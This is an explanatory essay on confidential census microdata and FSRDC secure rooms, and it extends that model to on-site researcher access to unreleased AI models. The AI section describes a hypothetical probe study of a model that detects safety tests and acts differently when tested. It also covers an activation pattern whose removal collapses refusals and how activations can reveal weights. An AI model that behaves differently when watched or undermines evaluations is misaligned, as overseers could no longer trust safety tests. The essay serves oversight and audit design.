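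In 2026 the Commerce Department proposed to count people at a "usual residence" that their tax records support, and to leave nearly all immigrants except lawful permanent residents out of the count that decides each state's seats in Congress. Talking Points Memo's *Commerce Overruled Treasury Concerns in Push to Narrow Census Count* describes internal edits to the proposal, in which Treasury officials wanted to use tax information only to corroborate other evidence of where someone lives. Commerce refused, replying that administrative records are sometimes the only or best evidence available. The Census Bureau was also considering a question about immigration status, and in October the watchdog group CREW urged it to withdraw the new definition of residence and the plan to collect data on legal status.

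This proposal would not hand anyone's records to the police, and counting people is a statistical purpose. But a file that recorded each resident's immigration status would be far more tempting to an enforcement agency than the files the Bureau holds now, and only the law would prevent its later use for enforcement. *Inside Commerce efforts to break data siloes and improve integrity* (Robles, 2026), published in September, also describes the department's efforts to join its separate data systems. Separate systems are inefficient, but they limit how much any one official can look up.

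The department's ban on statistical noise is a different kind of case. It shows that appointees can overrule the Bureau's specialists on how to protect confidentiality, but it is more likely to reduce the data available than to expose people's information. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reports that the Bureau may publish less data for redistricting and other uses. In Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, officials concede that the ban will make some data impossible to publish.

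None of these accounts shows officials taking identifiable answers from the Bureau's research files and using them against people. The case for treating the government as the bigger risk therefore depends on how many people a single government order could expose. Suppose researchers exposed ten people every year, and each year there was a 1% chance of a government order that exposed a million. The government would then expose an average of 10,000 people a year, compared with the researchers' ten. The 1% figure is invented, but it would have to be a thousand times lower for the two risks to be equal.

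This comparison doesn't justify weaker rules for researchers, because the Bureau can reduce both risks and a researcher's leak would do more damage when people already distrust the agency. Years before DOGE, in a 2018 survey that Bates helped to report, 28% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that the Bureau would not keep their 2020 census answers confidential.

The comparison is more useful for deciding where extra protection should go. Better cameras in the FSRDCs would not protect against a political order, because the Commerce Department runs the cameras. An agency could do more by not collecting the most dangerous facts, or by destroying the file that connects names to research codes once it has finished linking records. However, nobody could then add new data about the same people, and the economist could not have linked her list of retrained workers to their earnings.

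## What the research yields and who is left out

Castro reports in *Unlocking New Insights through Restricted Microdata* (2024) that the FSRDC network had over 1,200 active researchers and 572 active projects in 2023, more than three times as many projects as in 2014. The FDZ has more than 1,000 users a year. In July 2026 the SRS had 868 active projects, and ONS offered them 149 datasets. Counts of published papers are harder to find for Britain and Germany, so most of the evidence on what these services yield comes from American economics.

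Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, searched 91,570 economics papers by US-based authors from 1991 to 2019 and found 589 that used confidential Census data. The share rose from 0.21% to 1.27% over the period, which is still small. If the number of papers in 2019 was average for the period, 1.27% is about 40 papers, compared with 366 active FSRDC projects that year. Some of those projects weren't economics, though, and others would lead to papers later.

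About 15% of the papers appeared in the top five economics journals, compared with 8% of the others. Castro reports a much wider gap, 23% against 1%, probably because the 1% covers economics articles from everywhere, including those in many journals that Nagaraj and colleagues leave out.

Good economists may be more likely to use the data, so Nagaraj and colleagues also compared papers by the same author. Those with Census data were 50% more likely to appear in a top-five journal. But this comparison doesn't account for the choice of project, since an economist who has to wait most of a year for the records will probably use them for her best idea.

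### Center openings as a natural experiment

Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, compare economists by where they worked instead of which data they chose. Thirty-one centers opened in different places at different times between 1994 and 2019. If the timing was unrelated to how productive the local economists were about to become, the places still without a center show what would have happened in the others had no center opened there.

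The timing of center openings looks fairly haphazard. In interviews, administrators and users said some centers began with a change of university leadership or one professor's campaign, and some opened years after winning their grant. NSF also wanted regional balance, so Stanford had to wait until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had a center.

The study follows 10,060 empirical economists in the United States from 1990 to 2019. Software classified each paper as empirical or theoretical, and an economist counts as empirical if most of her first five papers were. About 79% never worked at an institution with local access. Another 928 gained access when a center opened, 615 gained it by moving, and 532 had it throughout.

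The main regression is

$$y_{ijt} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{PostFSRDC}_{jt} + \mu_i + (\delta_t \times \omega_j) + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here *y* is the output of economist *i* at university *j* in year *t*, and PostFSRDC switches from 0 to 1 when she gains local access. The term *μ* removes lasting differences between economists, such as talent. The term in brackets removes changes that affect all universities of similar research standing in the same year. The coefficient *β* is then the effect of the center.

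Suppose economists near a new center go from 0.12 top papers a year to 0.16, while similar economists elsewhere go from 0.12 to 0.14. The center's estimated effect would be 0.02 papers a year, since the other half of the rise would probably have happened without it.

| Output per economist per year | Sample average | Estimated effect of local access |
|---|---|---|
| Papers using FSRDC data | 0.005 | About +0.006, or 116–118% |
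| Papers citing FSRDC research | 0.041 | +26–42% |
| Papers in top general and field journals | 0.126 | +0.023, or about 18% |
| Papers weighted by citations | 4.9 | +1.24 to 1.71, or 25–35% |

Economists with local access also published more work that policy documents later cited. Barrientos, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses*, put the increase in top publications at 24%, presumably citing an earlier draft. The September 2024 version gives 18%.

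An extra 0.023 papers a year is one more top publication per economist every 43 years. A department with 30 empirical economists would gain about two every three years, a noticeable increase.

### How far to trust the estimates

Nagaraj and Tranchero give good evidence that the increase in research output wasn't simply due to universities spending more on economics when they opened a center. Output didn't rise before the openings, and theorists, who have little use for the data, gained nothing. The results hold for economists at other universities in the same city, who probably had no part in bringing the center there. Host departments didn't grow or hire more star economists either.

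It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the data themselves. Local access adds about 0.006 papers a year that use FSRDC data and 0.023 papers in top journals. Even if all the added papers using FSRDC data appeared in top journals, they would explain only about a quarter of the increase in top-journal papers. Excluding everyone who used the data shrinks the estimated effects by only 21–25%.

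The study attributes the rest to spillovers. Economists near a center hear about colleagues' findings and take up similar topics and methods. They also seem to turn to other government records, and interviewees mentioned that foreign records are often easier to get. The gains appear only among economists who cite FSRDC research or whose colleagues use the data. This fits the spillover explanation, but people who publish a lot also cite a lot, so the citation test may partly pick out productive economists.

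Top journals also have limited space. If the Chicago economist gets an extra paper into one of them, somebody else's paper probably stays out, so a center on every campus would not produce 18% more top papers nationally. Citations in policy documents aren't limited in this way, but they don't show that any policy changed.

Researchers in the comparison group could still travel to a center or work with a co-author who had access, so the study measures the value of having a center nearby, not of having the data at all. It can't show what remote access would achieve or whether a lighter review would do any harm. It also leaves out health research, demography and the benefits to the Census Bureau.

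Nagaraj and Tranchero roughly compare the benefits of a center with its costs. They infer from professors' salaries that a university values an extra top publication at $26,916, and they estimate that a center costs up to $185,000 a year to run, with 77% of that attributable to economics. Ignoring start-up costs, a center would need to produce about five extra top economics papers a year to pay for itself. At 0.023 extra papers per economist, that would take about 230 empirical economists. They conclude that a consortium of four or five institutions can justify a center. But a university gains even when its paper displaces a rival's, while the public may not, so the estimate is more useful to university deans than to Congress.

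### Two findings that needed the records

Published totals show how much an industry exports, but not which of its plants export. Economists with access to plant-level census records compared exporters with other plants in the same industry and found that exporters tended to be larger and more productive. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2024), in *U.S. Census Data in Economic Research*, credit such facts with inspiring Marc Melitz's 2003 model, perhaps the most widely used in the study of international trade.

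In the model, trade can make an industry more productive even if no plant improves. Suppose two plants employ 50 people each, one producing 10 units per worker and the other 6, for an average of 8. After trade opens up, the better plant expands to 75 workers and the other shrinks to 25, which raises the average to 9. Someone with only the industry totals might conclude that the plants themselves had improved.

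Castro's example is a 2017 paper that used census answers linked to employers' earnings records to study the widening earnings gap between men and women. Claudia Goldin, who won the 2023 Nobel prize in economics, was a co-author. A public survey can show that the gap grows as people get older, but it is much less useful for telling whether men moved to better-paying firms or got bigger raises than the women they worked with, because that requires knowing who shared an employer.

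### Who gets in

Of the 125 members of FSRDC consortia in 2024, 78 were R1 universities, the top American category for research activity. Castro counts only four universities from the next category down and five that mainly offer master's degrees. Another 25 members were organisations outside academia.

Published papers show a milder imbalance. Nagaraj and colleagues found that 42% of papers using Census data had an author from a top-ten department, compared with 35% of other papers. The gap in seniority was larger, with 59% of Census papers having an author who had already published in a top-five journal, compared with 38% of the others. They describe use as largely confined to established researchers at prestigious institutions. This slightly overstates the concentration, since more than half of the Census papers had no author from a top-ten department, but only 122 of the 342 institutions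 in their data produced a paper using Census data.

Distance is a large part of the problem. Use falls by more than half over the first 50 miles from a center, and one administrator said an hour's commute is enough to stop a researcher from applying. When Barrientos and colleagues did their feasibility study, one of them lived 417 miles from the nearest center, a round trip of about 14 hours by car.

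A professor with a grant who works far from the secure room can hire a research assistant, get the assistant Special Sworn Status and send them instead. Nagaraj and Tranchero found that users more than five miles from the host institution were mainly people with outside funding. Researchers whose universities don't belong to a consortium have to pay site fees, and the residence rule excludes recent arrivals to the country. A long wait is also worse for someone on a two-year contract than for a tenured professor.

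The network's planners tried to spread access, and less research-intensive universities gained centers at about the same pace as prestigious ones. The remaining inequality therefore has more to do with who can afford to use a center and who knows about it.

In preliminary results from the survey of prospective users that Castro reported, 29% of respondents at minority-serving institutions said they could easily find information about the centers, compared with 55% at predominantly white ones. On a four-point scale, the two groups were almost equally confident that they could design the research (3.1 and 3.2) and get support for a long project (2.7 and 2.8). This suggests that outreach would help more than training. But only 38 respondents came from predominantly white institutions, and the team recruited partly through existing FSRDC networks, which may have inflated that group's awareness.

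Outreach can also go wrong. In the focus groups, some researchers from underrepresented groups or institutions found the offer of mentoring condescending because they were already well trained. Fewer non-profits and government bodies took part than Castro's research partners had expected, apparently because they didn't think the centers were relevant to them.

In *The Gift of Federal Statistics*, which draws on 15 interviews with staff, researchers and funders, Sarathy and boyd call access "unpredictable, bureaucratic, and inequitable". They argue that the inequality arises partly because the centers use bureaucracy, trusted networks and a low profile to manage risk. An administrator who knows an applicant's supervisor has some idea whether the applicant will embarrass the Bureau. If the centers admitted more applicants they don't know, they would lose some of that protection and need something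 to replace it.

### Checking a paper without its data

Economics journals usually let readers check a paper by publishing its data and programs. In *Make Research Data Public?* (2010), Robert Moffitt, then editor of the *American Economic Review*, explained that the journal required authors to supply both for its website, and that most other leading journals had followed. He pointed out that about 90% of economic research used publicly available data anyway. Readers instead lacked a record of which cases the author had dropped, trimmed or filled in.

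Researchers who publish work from an FSRDC can supply their programs but not the data, so journals' data editors ask for directions for getting access instead. *DCAS Restricted data*, from the Social Science Data Editors, gives a sample statement in which the author discloses that all the results use confidential Census Bureau microdata and tells readers how to gain access.

Anyone who doubted the Chicago economist's estimates and wanted to follow those directions would have to get their own project approved, which includes showing how it would benefit the Bureau, and might wait about nine months to log in. Few people will do this to check someone else's table, especially when journals tend to prefer new results.

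By then, the files might be gone. The Bureau's policy is to archive project files for seven years, and TRACE notes that researchers are responsible for moving them into the archive. If the economist archives her files in 2028, publishes in 2031 and meets her sceptic in 2034, about a year of the archive period remains.

The data may also have changed. The Bureau tracks its datasets internally but gives them no permanent public identifier, so researchers can't cite the exact version they used. It has redesigned its main database of firms at least once, and someone checking a paper's results with the newer version could get a different answer even if the original author made no mistake. ONS, by contrast, provides permanent identifiers for citing SRS data and tries to give later projects the same version of a dataset.

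Checking should be easier still at Germany's FDZ, because a second researcher with a contract could send the original program through JoSuA and compare the results without travelling.

A validation server would go further. Users write their analysis on public or artificial data, and the server runs it on the real records. The Census Bureau offered a version of this through Cornell University until September 2022, for two artificial datasets. Staff still had to review the results, which takes time, so Barrientos and colleagues tested whether software could protect them automatically with differential privacy. This method adds enough random noise to hide whether any one person is in the data. For a released result *M*, any set of possible outputs *S*, and two datasets *X* and *X*′ that differ by one person, it requires

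$$\Pr(M(X) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(X') \in S)$$

A smaller *ε* means more privacy and more noise. One person changes a count of laid-off workers by only one, so a little noise is enough. But if earnings can reach $10 million, one person among 8,000 can move the average by about $1,250, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that. In tests on tax and survey data, the methods worked for simple statistics, but it was hard to produce accurate regression estimates and confidence intervals, which a sceptic would most often want to check.

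## What secure rooms show about on-site access to AI models

AI developers, like statistical agencies, hold material that outsiders want to study but that the developers can't safely send out. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Most outsiders therefore study the leading models by typing in questions and reading the answers.

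This is enough for a lot of research, but often not for explaining why a model behaves as it does. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 dangerous requests during a safety test. It may refuse such requests everywhere, or it may have refused these because it detected signs of a test. Its answers would look the same either way. A researcher who could see the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, would have a better chance of telling which explanation is right.

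### What questions and answers leave out

For several years, researchers have discussed options between publishing a model and keeping it private. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) credits Shevlane (2022) with the idea of structured access, in which the developer keeps control of the model and lets people use it through limited channels. Meta, for example, had a structured access program for its OPT-175B model, open to researchers in universities, government and civil society. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager examined the needs of outside researchers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites them, among others, for the point that existing interfaces are too shallow and inflexible for much outside research.

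In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe what auditors would gain from deeper access to AI models. An auditor with black-box access can only query the model. White-box access includes the weights and activations, so the auditor can run stronger attacks on the model, study its internal workings and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose which kind of access they had, because a black-box test that finds no problems is weaker evidence that there are none. Most third-party evaluations still use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

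Some studies also need particular versions of a model. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists earlier models in the same family, which developers often withdraw, and the base model, which has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. A developer can offer the base model through an ordinary interface without giving anyone the weights, so not everything on the list requires a secure room.

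Developers have a good reason to resist deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that, resources aside, the more access an auditor has, the closer the auditor is to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. The paper argues that auditors should have at least black-box access.

### Proposals for a room

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests two arrangements for powerful models that are too risky to publish. In the first, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, just as approved researchers have obtained data from UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American repository of genetic data. In the second, they would use the model in an environment where they could not access the raw weights.

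The two offer very different levels of protection. The first is a licensed file, which can end up listed for sale after it reaches approved institutions, as UK Biobank data did. The second is much closer to an FSRDC.

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "clean room" for an isolated physical or digital environment where people can analyse sensitive information. It pairs clean rooms with "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but have no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions.

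The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes a network with no connection to the outside world that contains "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Any system that needs direct access to a model's weights must run in an enclave, including systems for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal parts compute. Only code that has been tested and digitally signed may run there. The standard covers developers' own operations, but a visiting team could submit its code in the same way.

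### Which parts carry over

Much of the FSRDC design would need only small changes.

| Part | At an FSRDC | In a room for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's server | Holds the records | Holds the weights and activations |
| Thin client | Shows the server's screen | Does the same |
| Vetting | Background check and lifelong oath | Also covers ties to rival developers |
| Project approval | Tests need, benefit and feasibility | Tests whether the study needs inside access |
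| Logs | May reveal a search for one person | May reveal an attempt to read weights in bulk |
| Output review | Protects people and firms | Protects weights and trade secrets, and screens for dangerous methods |
| Graded sanctions | Run from suspension to a lifetime ban | Suit minor slips, but not theft of the weights |

The test of demonstrated need would work well for access to AI models. The Census Bureau asks whether public data could answer a researcher's question, and a developer could ask whether a model with published weights would be enough. A researcher developing a new way to read activations can probably start with a public model, but someone checking a developer's claim about its own unreleased model needs access to that model.

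The benefit test would be a bad rule for AI companies to copy, because a company could use it to favour studies that improve its products over studies that look for faults in them. A "public trust" criterion would be worse, because almost any critical finding could damage users' trust in the company.

Most AI studies might not need a secure room. Economists need to see their records to catch errors, but a researcher can't find errors by looking at a trillion weights. She could write her program on a public model, as German researchers do with the FDZ's test data, and send it to the developer to run on the private one. This method, called remote execution, suits a fixed experiment. A secure room is more useful when each result changes what the team wants to try next.

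### Three months with a model's activations

Suppose three university researchers want to know whether an unreleased model distinguishes safety tests from ordinary use. They write 10,000 prompts, half of them typical test questions and half realistic user requests. They plan to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations in one layer of the model to predict which kind of prompt produced them. If the probe predicts well on prompts left out of its training, the layer contains information that separates tests from ordinary use.

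That wouldn't prove that the model uses the information. The probe might also have learned a superficial difference, such as test questions being shorter. The team therefore matches the prompts for length and topic, then alters the activations while the model is running. If removing the "test" signal makes the model start agreeing to dangerous requests, the signal probably affects its behaviour.

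They get the code working on a public model at home. Then they spend 13 weeks in the developer's secure room:

| Item | Movement | Who checks it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis code | In | The developer's security staff test it for attempts to copy weights, then sign it |
| 10,000 prompts | In | Security staff scan the files for hidden programs |
| Weights and activations | Stay inside | The server blocks export, and security staff read the logs |
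| Probe accuracy by layer | Out | Security staff look for details of the model's design |
| Sample prompts and answers | Out | A specialist looks for usable instructions for causing harm |
| Paper and code | Out | The developer may propose cuts, and an independent reviewer settles disputes |

This design includes an independent reviewer, which an FSRDC does not have. The reviewer sees the uncut paper, has no financial tie to the developer, and can overrule the developer.

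The activations have to stay inside, partly because there are so many of them. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and 100 layers with 10,000 activations per layer. The weights take up one terabyte, and each token (a word or part of a word) produces a million activations. At 500 tokens per prompt, the team's 10,000 prompts produce five trillion activations. These take up ten terabytes at two bytes each, ten times as much as the model.

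They could also give the weights away. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of activations *x* by a table of weights *W* to get a new list *y*:

$$y = Wx$$

If *x* has 10,000 entries, someone with 10,000 sufficiently different examples of *x* and the matching *y* can solve for every number in the table *W*, apart from rounding errors. Each token provides one example, so the activations from about 20 prompts might reveal the whole table. The Census Bureau limits the number of estimates from one sample because of the same danger, but here a very small release is enough to expose the data.

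The probe's accuracy scores are much safer to release, but a chart with 100 points, one for each layer, would reveal that the model has 100 layers, which the developer may want to keep secret. The team could instead report accuracy for each tenth of the model's depth and lose little information.

The room's staff would have to review results faster than the Census Bureau does. If every release took six weeks, the team could hardly respond to a question about its first results before the 13 weeks ran out. Approval would also have to be faster, because the developer might replace the model during a wait of six or seven months, unless it kept the old version available.

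### Stealing weights and stealing secrets

Even one row stolen from a census file reveals something about a real person. A single model weight is useless to a thief, and a random tenth of the weights probably is too. But a thief with a complete copy has the whole model, and the developer can't get it back.

Different protections matter for a large AI model than for microdata, because the model would take far longer to photograph. Photographing the FDZ's sample of work histories would take about 70 hours. Photographing a trillion model weights would take almost 160 years, assuming 1,000 weights per photograph and one photograph every five seconds.

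A strict limit on how much data can leave would help a lot. If the team may take out ten megabytes a week, copying one terabyte through that channel would take about 1,900 years. But the limit is useless if data can leave another way, and one failure could be enough to lose everything. The developer should therefore worry much more about cables, ports and mistakes in the network than about the approved channel.

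A secure room can't stop a researcher from remembering trade secrets. Someone with access to the training code might learn a trick that makes training 20% cheaper, and could explain it to a rival in two sentences. On-site access may therefore protect weights better than it protects the documents and internal results that Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see. To protect those, a developer depends more on choosing people without ties to competitors and on contracts that restrict where they work next.

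### Who supplies the computing power?

A large model needs several specialised chips just to run, while an economist's regression uses a small share of a server. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone in this example fill five chips, and retraining the model would take many more.

Suppose the team needs 16 chips for 13 weeks at $3 per chip per hour. That comes to about $105,000, compared with $15,000 to $20,000 for a full year's site fee at an FSRDC. Loading the model only two days a week would cut the cost to about $30,000 if the developer can use the chips for something else on the other days.

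Few academic groups could pay this. The developer already has the chips and could donate computing power, but it could also ration it, and a team critical of the developer might have to wait longer. A public fund could instead pay for a fixed allocation for each approved project. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* raises the related worry that structured access could entrench existing inequalities among AI researchers. The FSRDCs give some grounds for this worry, since most members of their consortia are top research universities.

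### When the result itself is dangerous

Census reviewers can apply fairly mechanical rules, such as requiring at least three firms in each table cell, but no similar count shows whether a paragraph would help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network.

Suppose the team finds that removing one pattern from the activations cuts the model's refusal rate from 95% to 10%. The percentages are useful to the public and fairly safe to release. The pattern could help anyone who later stole the weights, and the method for finding it might work on models that people can already download. A reviewer could release the percentages, give the pattern to the developer and hold back the method for six months.

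Delaying publication of a method gives developers time to find a defence, whereas no software fix would make a person's tax record safe to release. But developers can't add that defence to copies of public models that people have already downloaded, and other researchers can't check a finding without its method. The reviewer would have to weigh the benefit of delay against these problems in each case, and a company has an obvious motive to describe an embarrassing result as dangerous.

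### The company under study runs the room

An AI developer has a strong interest in whether outsiders find its model safe, whereas the Census Bureau has little reason to care whether laid-off workers lose 10% or 30% of their earnings. If the developer chooses the researchers, approves the projects and checks the results, it could prevent unfavorable findings at each of those steps.

The best-documented trials of inside access come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review its report on whether its models might contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, then got more private evidence in writing and in conversation (METR 2025). Both the report and the review changed as a result.

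In the next trial, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

A third assessment involved deeper access to one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. This was roughly 28 person-weeks of work, somewhat less than the 39 in the activations example.

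In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't do much to narrow that range because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers.

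This reason is believable, since competitors could use a table of the methods that had saved Anthropic's researchers the most time to decide what to try first. But a company could use the same right to remove evidence that made it look reckless, and readers couldn't tell the difference. Readers of a paper written at an FSRDC don't see the records, but they do see the estimates behind its argument. Here the public got the main conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

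The agreement included some protection against abuse. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

The private material also let outsiders correct a public impression. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models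 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic let them publish that disagreement, which counts in its favour. But Anthropic chose to take part, and a company with more to hide could refuse. An independent reviewer who could reject redactions would strengthen the arrangement. So would an expiry date on redactions, since a training trick that is valuable in November 2026 may be common knowledge two years later.

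### Can the law open the door?

Several American proposals would make outside scrutiny more regular, but they differ in who gets inside.

| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An external auditor that each company hires | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Draft |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Independent verification organisations | Not law |
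| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | The government, which could demand the weights | Not law |

Under the accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

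Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This would rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but evaluators would still have an interest in being hired again.

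The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Celeste Maloy, one of its sponsors, called this "an outside set of eyes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

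Unlike researchers at a research data center, embedded evaluators work for the government and test what the law requires. A university team with a new idea about a model's activations would therefore still need another way to get access. The public would also depend on the government to publish the evaluators' findings. An administration that wanted a model released quickly, or was angry with a particular company, might pressure the evaluators.

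The 2025 bill takes the opposite approach to a secure room. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, developers would have to hand over whatever materials the program requested, including weights, code and training data, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Evaluators could then work without using the company's computers, but there would be a second copy of every leading model, which would give thieves another target.

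Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already opens private companies' data to outside researchers. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator vets the researcher and the project. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The regulator then sends the company a data request, which the company must meet.

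The company has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. Under a similar rule for AI, Anthropic could still have objected to releasing the evidence it redacted, but a regulator would have made the decision.

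The law is a good precedent for taking approval away from the company under study, but a weaker one for access to weights. It covers research on risks to society from large platforms, such as the spread of illegal content, and a platform can share a sample of its posts with researchers without handing over the whole system. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the code requires signatories to give evaluators adequate resources. The paper divides these into access to the model, information about it and enough time to test it, but companies still have plenty of room to dispute what counts as "adequate".

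### What developers object to

Developers mainly object that every extra person near the weights adds risk. Researchers can reply that the developer's own staff already work with the weights, and that three visitors who can run only signed code add little risk. This reply is convincing for a well-built enclave, but much less so for a developer with weak internal security, because visitors would then be using a system that hasn't been made safe for anyone. Such a developer should fix its security before admitting visitors, though it would need to do that anyway.

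Developers can also tell academics to use public models, which would suit many projects and save those researchers months of paperwork. But if researchers find no sign that a public model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, they still learn little about whether a larger private model with different training does. The public also has to rely on safety claims about the private model.

Visitors also take up staff time, because someone has to test their code, explain undocumented tools and review their results. The people who can do this are often the ones the company most wants on its own work. FSRDCs handle the problem by paying for a dedicated administrator. A developer could do the same, but would probably ask for a cap on the number of projects.

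A more basic objection is that auditors don't yet know how to judge what they would see. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a version of this objection to OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, arguing that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. That is a good reason not to treat an early audit as a certificate of safety, but it doesn't justify keeping researchers out, because they need access to realistic models to develop those methods.

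Critics worry about the opposite, that companies will welcome reviews they can shape. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that a working group designed together with the companies under review isn't independent enough, and that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. A secure room could also lack independence if the developer wrote its rules. In the activations example, the university team would need to know before its first day who could block publication of its paper, on what grounds, and how long an appeal would take.
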